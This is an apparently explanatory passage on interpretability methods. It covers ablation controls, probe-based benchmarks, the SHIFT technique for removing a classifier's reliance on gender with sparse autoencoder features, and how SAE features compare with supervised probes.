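A large edit may change the output simply because it is large. To test for this, the researcher can add a random vector with the same norm as the edit at the same positions. This is a fairly weak control, however, because a random direction may not correspond to anything the model uses. Ablating another feature of similar size at the same position, as Liu and Deng do, is a stronger control.

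The effect should also be specific. One benchmark, targeted probe perturbation, trains a separate probe for each of several classes and ablates the features linked to one of them:

score = (drop in the targeted probe's accuracy) − (average drop in the other probes' accuracy)

If ablating the features for "sports" lowers the sports probe's accuracy by 30 points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 2 points, the score is 28 points. If every probe loses 30 points, the score is zero, even though the effect on the sports probe is the same. Chanin notes that the benchmark uses only two datasets, so a researcher testing a particular label should choose other measures that suit it. For a feature labelled "French", these might include the model's fluency in Spanish and its accuracy in arithmetic.

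Redundancy can make a feature that the model uses seem unimportant. Suppose two features each have an activation of 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. A researcher who finds no effect should ablate features with similar labels or directions together, and compare the result with ablating an equally large group of unrelated features. Even then, later layers or the reconstruction error may make up for the loss.

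### SHIFT

Despite these problems, people can use feature explanations to make useful changes to a model. The best-known example is SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues developed to stop a classifier from relying on a spurious correlation. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession.

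SHIFT has four steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much ablating each feature would affect the classifier's performance on the training data, and keep the features with large effects. Here there were 67.
2. Inspect each feature by reading the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated.
3. Ablate the features that seem irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.
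4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The classifier's test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The first column of results gives the classifier's accuracy on profession. The second shows how often its answers matched the person's gender, where 50% would mean it did not rely on gender. The third gives its accuracy on profession for the group it classified least accurately.

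| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed most of the reliance on gender without using any examples of male nurses or female professors. Choosing SAE features by hand worked as well as choosing them with gender labels, and better for the worst-performing group. Marks and colleagues couldn't interpret neurons well enough to choose them by hand, and even choosing neurons with labels gave much worse results than using SAE features.

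It probably helped that SHIFT finds the features that affect the classifier before people interpret them, so no one had to assume that a feature with a convincing label affected the classifier. The people interpreting the features also saw each feature's effects on the output, not just the texts that activate it.

The experiment is less informative about individual explanations because it tested the 55 judgements together, so some could have been wrong without changing the result much. The people who made the judgements had also built the dataset and knew that gender was the problem, whereas in practice people may not know what to look for. Ablating many random sets of 55 of the 67 features would help show how much of the improvement came from the judgements.

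Researchers have since turned SHIFT into the spurious correlation removal benchmark from the previous section, which measures how much of the lost accuracy returns:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy without the spurious correlation − accuracy before)

By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. But the benchmark replaces human judgement with an automatic step. According to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, this step ablates the features that contribute most to a probe trained on the spurious label. The benchmark therefore needs the labels that SHIFT was meant to do without, and it doesn't test explanations.

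Its results are also hard to trust as a measure of SAE quality, because it gave a perfect dictionary such a low rank in Chanin's synthetic tests. Any score, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether the approach that Marks and colleagues used works.

### Comparison with supervised probes

When labelled examples are available, a probe trained on the raw activations is the natural alternative to an SAE feature. Kantamneni and others (2025) compared the two on many classification tasks, including some with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and found that classifiers built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over good probes on the raw activations. A later benchmark that Chanin describes uses 113 such tasks and tunes the strength of the probe's sparsity penalty by cross-validation, so that an SAE's score depends less on arbitrary training settings.

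These comparisons concern prediction, where a probe has the advantage of training directly on the answer. In the SHIFT experiment, an ordinary probe couldn't have solved the problem from the same data, because gender and profession matched perfectly and the labels didn't distinguish between them. Human judgements about features supplied the missing information. But with labelled examples of male nurses and female professors, a simple classifier reached 93.0% on profession, almost exactly the same as SHIFT with retraining.
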